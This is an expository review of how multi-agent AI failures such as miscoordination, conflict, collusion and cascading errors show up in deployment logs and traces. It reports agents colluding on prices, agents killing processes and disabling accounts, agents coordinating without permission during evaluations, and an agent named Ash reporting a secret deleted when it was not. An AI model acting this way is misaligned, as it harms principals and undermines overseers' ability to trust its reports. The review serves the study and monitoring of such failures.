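# Detecting multi-agent AI failures in deployment logs: what miscoordination, conflict, collusion, cascading errors and selection look like in the records

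## The risk categories and the records in which they might appear

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out (edits a file, sends a message, places an order), the model receives the result, and the loop repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from an ordinary call to a model. A multi-agent system is any setting in which two or more agents affect one another's results. The agents may belong to one company and share a codebase, or belong to strangers and interact in a market.

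A multi-agent system can fail even if every agent in it does what its owner asked. Two agents that follow the instructions of rival owners may work against each other, and an error that would be harmless in one agent's work may grow as other agents build on it. Researchers have drawn up taxonomies of these failures, mostly before many agents were in use. Developers, the companies that deploy agents, platforms and shared services all keep some records of the agents now in use. Here, "deployment log" means any such record made while the agents were in real use. The question is whether a person reading these logs could tell that one of the predicted failures had happened, and which one.

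### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

The vocabulary comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. They sort failures by whether the people responsible for the system want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' goals agree.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Agents have the same goal only if they rank all outcomes identically, as members of a team that wins or loses a prize together do, but rivals for the prize do not. Such agents have a best joint result, and they miscoordinate to the extent that they fall short of it. Hammond and colleagues built a small laboratory case with two driving agents that shared the goal of letting an ambulance through. They trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right and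 the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

Conflict means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The technical definition is broader than the everyday one and covers any outcome, in a setting where goals partly overlap, that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. Agents that overfish a shared lake are in conflict in this sense, even if none has attacked another. The taxonomy lists no failure mode for agents whose goals are wholly opposed, because one agent's gain is always another's loss and they have nothing to cooperate about.

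Agents collude when they cooperate even though those responsible for them want them to compete or act independently. The standard example is sellers fixing prices. Another is an agent that is supposed to check a second agent's work but instead helps it pass the check. Hammond and colleagues concede that collusion has no universal definition. In ordinary usage the word also implies secrecy, a victim and often a broken law, but software agents can collude without any of these.

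The distinctions matter in practice because an operator who misreads the log may apply a fix that causes a different failure. Agents with identical preferences can coordinate if one announces its plan and the rest follow, so a message channel is the obvious cure for miscoordination. But in the laboratory experiments of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), competing sellers with a private message channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a similar problem in training, where teaching agents to defer to one another makes large-scale collusion more likely and training them to compete may cause conflict.

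Beside the three failure modes stand seven risk factors, which are conditions that can bring the failures about:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, or cannot believe what others tell them.
- Network effects: small changes in the agents, or in the links between them, greatly change how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to keep and use, favour bad behaviour.
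- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops and unpredictable swings.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or can make threats that are all too believable.
- Emergent agency: a group shows goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: large numbers of interacting agents create new methods of attack and new targets.

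Hammond and colleagues say that this list is neither complete nor free of overlap.

Cascading errors and selection are in this list rather than among the failure modes because neither depends on the agents' goals. A cascade, which falls under network effects, is an error that spreads because later agents rely on earlier agents' output. In another of the report's own experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote each of 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the researchers put the same factual questions to a model that had the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The chain involved no conflicting goals, and the same errors could have built up in a chain of rivals. Selection works over a longer timescale. Developers, customers and regulators decide which agents people keep using, copy or ban, and over many such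 decisions the population shifts, perhaps towards agents that miscoordinate, fight or collude.

A single incident can therefore be both a cascade and a conflict, as when an agent passes on a false report and two others come into conflict over it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, makes nearly the same distinction, attributing conflict and collusion to incentives, and cascading failures and selection pressures to the structure of the system. Reid and colleagues use a different classification, based on who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations under agreed rules, or nobody in particular. Their scheme is less useful for naming a failure than for working out who could do anything about it.

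### Goals in the definitions, actions in the logs

Identifying any of the three failure modes requires knowing what the agents were trying to achieve and what the people responsible for them intended. The central difficulty in detecting these failures from logs is that logs mainly record what the agents did.

A small invented example shows it. Two coding agents, A and B, work in the same repository, and the log has these entries:

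| Time | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A | writes `prices.py`, changing 140 lines |
| 10:09 | B | writes `prices.py`, changing the same 140 lines |
| 10:15 | A | writes `prices.py`, file now identical to its 10:02 version |
| 10:21 | B | writes `prices.py`, file now identical to its 10:09 version |

The standard terms for such records come from conventional software. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, the introduction to a common toolkit for recording what programs do, defines a log in the narrow sense as a timestamped message, like each row above. A span covers one unit of work and carries its name, its timing and further details, such as the file and the number of lines. A trace links the spans that belong to one request. For an agent, a trace links the model calls, tool uses and messages that make up one task. Agent A's task makes one trace and agent B's makes another,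 so neither trace contains the collision. To find the collision, somebody has to notice that the same file name occurs in both.

Real deployments vary a good deal in what they record in their traces. The table contains only outcome data, meaning actions and results without the instructions, messages or text of the agents' reasoning. At least three explanations are consistent with this data.

The four rows could record miscoordination, conflict or normal operation. If both agents were told to repair the same failing test but can't communicate, each may find unfamiliar code in the file and restore its own version, which is miscoordination. If the agents have different principals (the people or organisations on whose behalf they act), and one principal wants prices in dollars while the other wants euros, the rows record a conflict. The rows could also be normal operation, in which A loads temporary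 settings before each test run and B restores the standard file afterwards, as both owners expect. Telling these cases apart takes the agents' instructions, which the four rows don't include.

Anthropic's laboratory experiments produced real versions of the two unhappy stories. In one, groups of agents built a computer game together. With two of the older models, the agents' proposed changes often clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. In the other, researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon mistook one another for saboteurs and began disabling accounts and killing processes. Anthropic reports that behaviour seen in real deployment inspired the second experiment. The researchers knew whether the agents in each experiment shared a goal because they had written the prompts, but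 someone with only the file history would have to infer it.

The intentions of the people responsible are even harder to find in the log. They may be set out in a contract or in competition law, or known only to whoever set up the system. If two agents match each other's prices to the penny, that may be collusion if they work for rival shops, but it is company policy if they work for two branches of the same shop. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, lists the "boundary problem", the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation, among the open challenges for any attempt to control collusion.

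One response is to treat goals as a summary of behaviour. Hammond and colleagues ascribe a goal to a group of agents as a whole only where doing so helps to predict what the group will do. Similarly, when Reid and colleagues write that agents are "colluding", they mean a pattern of behaviour and its effects, and make no claim about humanlike intent. This is sensible, and it means analysts don't have to look for mental states in the log. They still need evidence to tell goals apart, though, since a shared goal and a pair of opposed goals predict the same four rows.

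*DIG to Heal* (2026) takes the more drastic approach of leaving goals out. It defines failures only by the observable structure of the agents' interactions, without looking inside the agents or at what the task means. Its main classes are work that gets lost or is never finished, and work that the agents handle in a wasteful or risky way. A program can check for these failures directly. But the scheme assumes that the agents are cooperating, and the overwritten file raises the question of whether they are.

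### What makes a pattern a signature

Since few patterns prove anything by themselves, it helps to say exactly how much a given pattern counts for. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(pattern given failure) / P(pattern given rival explanation)

A pattern is a signature of a failure if this ratio is greater than 1 for the rival explanations being considered, whether harmless or merely different. This means the pattern is more probable if the failure occurred than if a rival explanation is true. The higher the ratio, the stronger the signature. A ratio of 1 means the pattern is no evidence either way.

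Suppose that the two coding agents come from a large company with many such pairs, and that the probabilities are as follows (the figures are invented):

| Pattern | Opposed instructions | Shared goal, no communication | Routine clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated overwriting within an hour | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| One agent removes the other's write access | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Repeated overwriting has a ratio of 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 for conflict against routine clean-up, and 0.60 / 0.60 = 1 for conflict against miscoordination. It is therefore a weak signature of conflict if the only alternative is clean-up, and it can't distinguish conflict from miscoordination between agents that were unable to communicate. Removing the other agent's access has a ratio of 300 for conflict against either alternative.

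How worried to be also depends on how common the failure is. If 1 pair of agents in 100 has opposed instructions and the other 99 are doing routine clean-up, the odds of conflict start at 1 to 99. Overwriting multiplies those odds by 3, giving 3 to 99, or a probability of about 3%, so an alarm triggered by every bout of overwriting would be false 33 times out of 34. Removal of the other agent's access multiplies the starting odds by 300 instead, giving 300 to 99, or about 75%. The absence of a strong signature is much weaker evidence than its presence. If neither agent has removed the other's access, the ratio is 0.70 / 0.999, or about 0.7, which changes the odds little because most conflicts in this example never go that far. When both patterns appear, multiplying the 3 by the 300 is valid only if the two occur independently under each explanation, which is doubtful when the same agents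 produce both in the same episode.

In the worst case, every pattern the data could contain has a ratio of 1. The two explanations are then observationally equivalent, so more data of the same kind will never help tell them apart.

Real figures for the denominator have to come from agents behaving normally, and people often skip this step. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes this omission in a case where agents had used a wiki as an improvised message board. The investigators had shown convincingly that the agents coordinated, but had not measured the amount of coordination against an explicit null model, a statistical account of what the records would look like without coordination.

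Estimating the numerator requires cases in which the failure is known to have happened, and most of those come from experiments. Results can vary widely even between runs of the same experiment. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten agents that could rob, punch or intimidate one another, all of which it classes as conflict. In three runs under identical rules, with nothing to stop the agents, the number of such acts ranged from 0 to 33. An estimate from any one of those runs would have been nearly worthless, and a simulated town may not resemble a company's servers.

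Hammond and colleagues call for studies of "how well these tests and simulations match real-world deployments". They had mostly experimental evidence themselves, as ten of their 13 case studies are experiments, run by them or by others. The other three are historical and concern petrol-pricing algorithms, the stock-market crash of May 2010 and automated weapons. None of these three involves agents built on language models.

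Newer incidents only partly fill this gap. Anderson, writing in August 2026, discusses three. In two, agents from OpenAI and from Anthropic coordinated without permission during cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for those evaluations. Only the third came from live use, when a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate Claude agents.

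## What agent deployments record and what they leave out

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI assistant to reorder laboratory gloves at a good price. The assistant is an orchestrating agent, which divides a job into parts and gives some of them to other agents. It checks the stock list and starts a sub-agent to compare suppliers, and the sub-agent agrees a price with another company's sales agent. Each step can leave a record, but no single organisation holds all the records, and the usual logging conventions leave out most of the text that would explain them.

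### The spans that one request leaves

The closest thing to a common format is OpenTelemetry's set of conventions for generative AI, which name the spans that agent software should write and the fields that belong in each. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the creation and running of agents, while OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers searches and tool use. If the purchasing company's software followed both, the glove order would leave roughly these spans:

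| Step | Span | Usual fields | Off by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request reaches the assistant | `invoke_agent purchasing` | agent's name, ID and version, if available; model | instructions, messages |
| The assistant asks its model what to do | `chat` | model, amount of text in and out | prompt and reply |
| The assistant reads the stock list | `execute_tool read_stock` | tool name, call ID | what it asked the tool for |
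| The sub-agent starts | `invoke_agent suppliers` | as for the assistant | instructions, messages |
| The sub-agent searches a price catalogue | `retrieval catalogue` | ID of the catalogue | search text, documents found |
| The sub-agent contacts the sales agent | `execute_tool contact_seller` | tool name, call ID | the offer it sent |

The last column holds most of what an analyst would want. In the example of the two coding agents that kept overwriting `prices.py`, the file name is an argument to the writing tool, and traces don't record arguments by default. A trace with only the usual fields would show that each agent wrote a file twice, but not that both wrote to the same file. The analyst would have to get that from the repository.

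Text is left out for privacy, since prompts and search queries often contain customers' details or business secrets. OpenTelemetry attaches a warning about sensitive information to the search-text field. The conventions leave the retention period, storage location, access rights and removal of personal details to the operator (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). A company can therefore follow them whether it keeps every message for years or keeps none.

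The conventions are also unfinished. According to Wang, OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, which was still labelled "Development" and had no official release by 21 August. Field names change between versions. For example, Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the old name will miss records that use the new one. Spans appear only if the agent's framework or developer has supplied the code to produce them. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage, which makes rare failures especially easy to miss.

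### How the trace identifier travels, and where it stops

All the spans in a trace carry the same identifier. When an agent calls a tool on another machine, it has to send the identifier along with the request, or the tool's spans will start a new trace. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. The accepted proposal on tracing from the Model Context Protocol puts the identifier in a part of the request called `_meta`. Its example, a request to a weather tool, carries this value:

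`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long string after them identifies the trace, and the shorter string identifies the span that made the call. The final digits indicate whether the caller may be recording the trace. A tool server that reads the value can label its own spans with the same trace identifier and record the calling span as their parent. Anyone who collects both sets of spans can then join them.

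Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, part of the developers' guide to the protocol's Ruby toolkit, says the toolkit passes the trace identifier on unchanged but leaves the developer to connect it to a tracing system. If the developer skips this step, the trace breaks, but the tool still works, so there is no visible failure.

When a buyer's agent calls another company's sales agent, a complete trace depends on the supplier's cooperation rather than on technology. The supplier has no duty to continue the buyer's trace. Even if it does, it stores its spans in its own system, where the buyer can't read them. The buyer's log might then show that a call to the sales agent began at 10:02 and returned a price at 10:09, but not what the sales agent did in those seven minutes.

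### Which task an action belonged to

Even an unbroken trace, which links each step to the one that caused it, does not record on whose authority the agent took each step. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) calls such a grant of authority a delegation. A principal issues it to an agent, and it stays in force across separate runs and traces. A delegation can produce several unconnected traces, for instance when an agent retries a failed step later, and a single trace can also contain work done under several delegations.

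Mishra and Sharad prove that ordinary logs do not determine which actions belong to which delegation. In their example, one agent holds two delegations at once and leaves six events in two traces, spread over Drive (files), Slack (chat) and Confluence (a company wiki). The last two columns give two ways of dividing the events between the delegations:

| Event | Action | Trace | Division by trace | Another division |
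|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive: read r1 | A | delegation 1 | delegation 1 |
| 2 | Slack: read r2 | B | delegation 2 | delegation 1 |
| 3 | Drive: read r3 | A | delegation 1 | delegation 2 |
| 4 | Confluence: read r4 | B | delegation 2 | delegation 2 |
| 5 | Slack: post r5 | B | delegation 2 | delegation 1 |
| 6 | Drive: write r6 | A | delegation 1 | delegation 2 |

In the right-hand column, delegation 1 might be "read this document and this chat, then post a reply", and delegation 2 might be "read this document and this wiki page, then write them up". The tasks in both columns are sensible, and both columns produce the same six-line log. But if r1 is confidential, the difference between them matters a good deal, because the right-hand column is the only one in which the delegation that read r1 also posted to Slack.

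The right-hand column is not the alternative that Mishra and Sharad print. They give delegation 1 everything that happened in Drive. But all the Drive events are also in trace A, so their rule picks the same three events as the division by trace, and the example fails as it stands. The general proof doesn't depend on it. Let E be the events, R the causal links between them, *a* the details of each event (who, what, when) and D the assignment of events to delegations. Producing a log is then a function:

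F(E, R, *a*, D) = (E, R, *a*)

F takes D as an input, but no field in the log records it. F gives the same log for any two assignments of the same events, so nobody can recover the assignment from the log. With six events and two delegations that each have at least one event, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible assignments, all consistent with the log.

The proof is this short mainly because it assumes that no field encodes the delegation, even indirectly. All 62 assignments are possible, but they need not be equally likely. If r1, r2 and r5 are about gloves while r3, r4 and r6 are about freezers, an analyst has good reason to prefer the right-hand column. The assignments are therefore not observationally equivalent, and although the proof rules out certainty, the analyst can still guess well.

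How well delegations can be recovered from logs depends on the workload. Mishra and Sharad generated artificial logs and tried to recover the delegations by three methods. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events where an agent read from several tools in parallel, and 4% where it retried many steps. The median delegation was split into 35 disconnected pieces in the first workload and 55 in the second. Where sub-agents worked inside one connected trace, the same method recovered a median of 100%. A method that merged events by trace, time, user and tool had a median of 100% in all three workloads, but the measure counts only how many of a delegation's own events end up in its group, so putting every event in one big group would also score 100%. The workloads were also meant to be hard, and only 60% to 80% of the events had a trace identifier. The results therefore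 show how badly such methods can do, but are weak evidence of how they would do at a typical company.

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation at the moment of action. They route tool calls through a gateway, a checkpoint between the agents and their tools. The gateway gives each delegation an identifier, ties it to a verified principal, and adds the identifier to every call. A second identifier links a sub-agent's delegation to the one it came from. The gateway also translates each tool's commands into a few common verbs (read, write, share, invoke), so one search can cover all the tools. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it "unknown", which lets an analyst tell missing data from an action that nobody delegated. In a small trial, the gateway added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

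Mishra and Sharad do not claim that any of this reveals intent. In their example, a user asks an agent for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales figures, then opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large Slack channel. Their schema would record all these actions under one delegation and could flag the widening scope. It would not show whether the agent had made a mistake, followed an instruction that someone had planted in a document, or done what the user wanted. In the `prices.py` case, the schema would show whether agents A and B worked for the same principal. That would help to separate conflict from miscoordination, but not conclusively, because one principal can give two agents contradictory instructions and the schema doesn't store instructions.

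### What each observer can see

At least four kinds of organisation could hold a piece of the glove order.

| Observer | Sees | Misses | Message content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | every call to its own models | calls to other providers' models; what the tools really did | passes through its servers; storage depends on its terms |
| Deployer (the purchasing company) | its own agents' instructions and traces | the other company's instructions and traces | its own choice, off by default under OpenTelemetry's conventions |
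| Platform (a marketplace or messaging service) | messages and deals between all its users' agents | instructions, reasoning, anything done elsewhere | needed for delivery; storage depends on its rules |
| Shared service (a repository, cache or wiki) | reads and writes by every agent that uses it | the task behind each read or write | holds the files or pages themselves, sometimes with past versions |

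A provider whose model runs both the buying and the selling agent receives the text of both sides of the negotiation, which neither company does. To use it, the provider would have to notice that two customers' calls belong to one conversation, and its privacy commitments may not allow it to look. A repository holds none of the agents' reasoning, but it is the one place where the collision over `prices.py` is obvious. Agents can also leave messages in shared services, as the ones that turned a wiki into a message board did, and a log of direct messages would not contain that exchange. A cache, which keeps recent results for reuse, provides less evidence because it may overwrite its contents within minutes and log little more than which entry somebody requested.

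A gateway gives the deployer a wider view of its own agents, but only of the traffic that passes through it. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, a company that sells a gateway, says that planning, searches and tool use inside the application need their own instrumentation. TrueFoundry also lets customers remove prompts and replies from traces before exporting them, while keeping the model's name, the timings and the amount of text. This protects privacy, but an outside auditor who receives such traces gets little more than outcome data, without the text that would be most useful for telling one failure from another.

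### An agent's report and the state of the system

An agent's own account of its work is often the easiest record to read, but *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, gives several reasons to check it. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to mislead and break a group of agents that had email accounts, a chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. The services were real, but this was a laboratory study and most of the provocations were deliberate.

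In one case, a researcher told an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, a made-up password in confidence and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole email account instead. After the researcher approved this twice, Ash wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the email still there.

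A log of Ash's commands would have supported the false report, because the reset did run. The log and the report both came from the agent's side, but the mistake was about what was on the mail company's servers. If a second agent had relied on the report, that agent's log would have shown a reasonable decision based on bad information. An analyst would need to check the mailbox to find where the error began.

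In the other cases, too, the agent's report did not match the state of the system. When asked to watch a file for changes, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. Another agent, asked for all the emails from the past 12 hours, listed six. When the researcher told it to check again, it found 18. These cases don't show an intention to deceive, since an honest mistake would produce the same mismatch as a lie. Shapira and colleagues make no claim about the agents' inner states.

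A record is independent only if the agent cannot change it. These agents kept their own daily logs, but they could edit any file in their workspace, including those logs and their operating instructions. Protection against such changes seems uncommon in research systems. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found little reporting of traces that reveal tampering or carry proof of their origin. The selection of works was not exhaustive, and commercial systems may protect their records better.

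### Accounts, agents and people

Logs attribute actions to accounts, but an agent, a person or both may control an account. Moltbook, an online forum reserved for AI agents, gathered 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues, but a registration does not show who decides what the account posts. The day after the email episode, Ash published a long description of it on Moltbook. The agent wrote the post, but only after its owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. The forum's copy would not show that request. It might look the same if Ash had posted on its own initiative, or if a person had written the text and submitted it from Ash's account.

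The timing of posts could help a little in telling agents from people. OpenClaw, the software that ran these agents, wakes each agent every 30 minutes by default to check for work. An agent on its timer is therefore more likely than a person typing to post at regular half-hour intervals. But a person can write a script that posts on a timer, and an agent that waits for its owner's requests will be active when its owner is. The second case matters because people prompted most of what the agents did in the study, and the agents rarely used their timers even when told to act independently.

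The researchers misread one exchange. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. The researchers then learned that a person had stepped in every few messages and made the agents write more. Someone counting messages between the two agents could easily have mistaken this for a runaway loop. When the team later set up a loop on purpose, the agents ended it themselves after about an hour.

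### Records that stop at the company's edge

An investigator who finds the agent behind an action usually also wants to know which person or company is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways the records can fail to show this, even inside one organisation. Several principals' agents may share a login, an agent may serve many people without recording whose task it is working on, or the company may never have tied its agents to named owners. They think existing identity standards can close all three gaps.

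Failures are harder to diagnose when they involve more than one company. Reid and colleagues give the example of a firm that authorises its buying agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises partway through the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The firm's access system now shows a limit of $10,000, the agent's log would show $20,000, and the seller has what looks like a valid order. Each record is accurate but incomplete. To the seller, the firm could appear to be trying to back out of a deal, and only someone with all three records could see that the agent had relied on an outdated permission.

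Reid and colleagues propose a shared audit system. Every agent would have an identity that the other side can check, each company would sign the records of its own agents' actions, and a common log would reveal any later alteration. They note that a signature commits a company to its version of events but does not prove that the events took place. They also warn that some patterns are invisible to any single participant. If thousands of shopping agents switch to the same energy supplier after a small price cut, each customer's log contains one sensible purchase, and the mass switch is visible only if somebody pools the data.

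Investigators rarely get such material. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident reports tend to leave out sensitive information, such as the agent's reasoning. Reid and colleagues add that the main incident databases capture harms only once they are public, so they miss the subtler failures that companies find internally. Failure counts from those databases therefore reflect what becomes news more than how often failures occur.

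The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic recording of events. Makers and deployers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the high-risk obligations. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems in listed fields such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. A glove-buying assistant would probably fall outside both groups. Where the logging duty does apply, it covers each system's own events and doesn't require a common identifier across companies, so a buyer and a seller could both comply fully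 and still be unable to match their logs.

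## Whether outcomes alone can separate miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Even a complete and endless record of what every agent did, from every company involved, would not be enough to tell some pairs of failures apart if it left out instructions, messages and reasoning text. A game with two players and two choices shows why. The evidence in this section is mostly mathematical. The real data come from wireless networks, public contracts and airlines, and none come from live deployments of agents built on language models.

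### When data can identify a cause

Whether we could answer a question from a given kind of data is separate from how much of that data we would need. Economists call the first issue identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of how they use the idea, describes it roughly as whether we would know the answer if we knew everything we could learn from unlimited data of that kind.

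To make this exact, let each possible cause c produce a probability distribution P_c over the logs that an investigator might see. The cause is identifiable if

P_c = P_c′ only when c = c′

so that different causes always give different distributions. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, state the same condition by saying that the map from causes to distributions must be injective, meaning that no two causes lead to the same place. Causes that do are observationally equivalent, and more observations never separate them, as *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

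Identifiability depends on the kind of data, so a cause that can't be identified from actions alone may become identifiable when messages are also available. It also depends on a model of how the data came about, which Lewbel argues is true even of pure experiments. For agents, the model has to connect goals to actions. The usual assumption is that agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can given what the others do.

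### Two games with the same log

Two agents, A and B, each run a job every night on a shared server. Each picks one of two time slots, L or R, without seeing the other's pick. Over 10,000 nights, the log shows each of the four combinations about a quarter of the time.

One explanation is that the agents share a goal. Jobs in the same slot slow each other down, and both agents want both jobs done, so both gain when they differ. Call this game slot sharing. Another explanation is that A's job copies data from B's while B's is running, and B's principal wants to prevent that. A then wants to match B's slot and B wants to avoid A's, which is the classic game of matching pennies. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

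| A's pick, B's pick | Slot sharing | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| L, L | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| L, R | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| R, L | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| R, R | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Suppose A picks L with probability p and B picks L with probability q. In slot sharing, A gets 1 − q on average from picking L and q from picking R. These are equal when q is ½, so A can then do no better than toss a coin. The same reasoning applies to B. In matching pennies, A gets q on average from L and 1 − q from R, while B gets 1 − p from L and p from R. Each player's two payoffs are again equal when p and q are both ½. Independent coin tosses are therefore an equilibrium of both games, and in each game they produce every combination of picks a quarter of the time.

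In slot sharing this is miscoordination, since the agents average ½ each when they could have 1. Matching pennies must be changed slightly to count as conflict, because its players' goals are wholly opposed and the taxonomy of Hammond and colleagues has no failure mode for that case. Suppose each agent also gains 2 whenever the other picks L, say because a job in slot R delays the other company's backups. An agent's own pick doesn't affect its bonus, so its incentives and the log stay the same. But the coin tosses now give each agent 1.5 on average, whereas if both picked L every night, A would get 3 and B would get 2. Both lose by failing to agree, so this is conflict in the taxonomy's sense.

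The log also fits two unconnected agents, each told to pick a slot at random. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) makes the general point that data in which no variable depends on any other are compatible with every causal structure.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agents remember nothing from previous nights. If they did remember, two agents with a shared goal could keep their picks after the first night on which they differed, and the clashes would stop after two nights on average. In matching pennies, an agent that kept its pick would soon lose every night. The order of the entries would then distinguish the two games, even though the totals don't.

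### How many games fit one log

Inverse game theory tries to infer players' payoffs from their actions. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) study an observer who, like someone reading the slot log, sees only pairs of actions from an unknown equilibrium. They estimate the whole set of payoffs under which the observed play would be an equilibrium, rather than a single best guess.

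For the slot log, this set is easy to write down. Let a_LR be A's payoff when A picks L and B picks R, and so on. A is willing to toss a coin only if both slots are equally good against B's coin tosses:

a_LL + a_LR = a_RL + a_RR

This is one equation with four unknowns. Slot sharing satisfies it (0 + 1 = 1 + 0), and so does matching pennies (1 + 0 = 0 + 1). So do four zeros, which describe an agent indifferent to the outcome. Barbara and colleagues note that zero payoffs fit any equilibrium of any game. Data from another 10,000 nights would make the frequency estimates more precise but would not add a second equation.

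They also find that even very rare actions can change what we can infer about an agent's preferences. If B always picks L and A always picks R, then R must be at least as good for A as L. But if A picks L even once in a million nights, an exact equilibrium requires the two to be equally good for A. No log of fixed length can rule out a sufficiently rare pick, and the researchers prove that the number of observations needed in such cases has no upper limit. The problem becomes solvable if we assume that agents play every action they use with at least some minimum probability, or if we accept play that is only close to an equilibrium.

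Analysts can shrink the set of possible payoffs by assuming more. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) assumes noisy players, who choose better actions more often but not always, so the frequencies of their choices indicate how much better those actions are. If the players try too few of their options, the method still leaves a set of possible payoffs. It is also designed for competitive games, so applying it to the slot log would mean assuming that the agents were competing, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) is more cautious. It computes how large the set of consistent games is, so analysts can tell when the set is small enough to treat as a single answer.

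Knowing the game isn't enough to predict the log either. Slot sharing has three equilibria: A always takes L and B takes R, the reverse, and the coin tosses. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the same difficulty for two firms deciding whether to enter a market. When the theory allows more than one equilibrium, it predicts a set of outcomes rather than one, which can prevent economists from working out the firms' payoffs exactly.

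### Breaking the tie

One way to separate the two games is to give both agents a shared signal, such as the date. A could take L and B could take R on odd dates, and they could swap on even dates. In slot sharing, neither agent gains by departing from this plan, because that would cause a clash. If the agents adopt the plan, the clashes disappear.

Agents can even work out such a plan themselves. In *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, Cigler and Faltings (2014) describe agents that share radio channels and all see the same number, which is unrelated to the task. Each agent keeps a table with one action for each value of the number, and after a collision it gives up its channel for that value with some probability. Cigler and Faltings prove that the agents settle on a plan without collisions fairly quickly. Another team built the method into a real wireless network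 and got two to three times the throughput of random access. But the agents have to be willing to cooperate, because one that never gives up its channel can keep it for itself.

In matching pennies, a signal changes nothing. The relevant concept is a correlated equilibrium, for which Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, gives the standard definition: a signal recommends an action to each player, and each does best to follow its own recommendation after seeing it. Let p_LR be the probability that the signal sends A to L and B to R. A, who wants to match, will follow only if

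p_LL ≥ p_LR and p_RR ≥ p_RL

and B, who wants to differ, will follow only if

p_RL ≥ p_LL and p_LR ≥ p_RR

Together these give p_LL ≥ p_LR ≥ p_RR ≥ p_RL ≥ p_LL. The chain starts and ends with p_LL, so all four probabilities must equal ¼, and the log looks exactly as it did before. *Correlated optimin* (2026) proves more generally that when two players' goals are wholly opposed, every correlated equilibrium gives them the same payoffs they would get without a signal. The version with the bonus gives the same four inequalities because the bonus cancels out, so a signal can't end that conflict either.

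If the clashes stop once a signal is available, the game is not matching pennies. If they continue, the agents may have opposed goals, or they may share a goal and have ignored the signal, since tossing coins is still an equilibrium of slot sharing even with a signal.

In a random selection of pairs, an operator could also replace B with a script that picks L 70% of the time. A should then pick R more often if its goal is to differ from B, and L more often if its goal is to match. This works only if A can learn B's habits, so an agent with no memory would need a list of B's recent picks.

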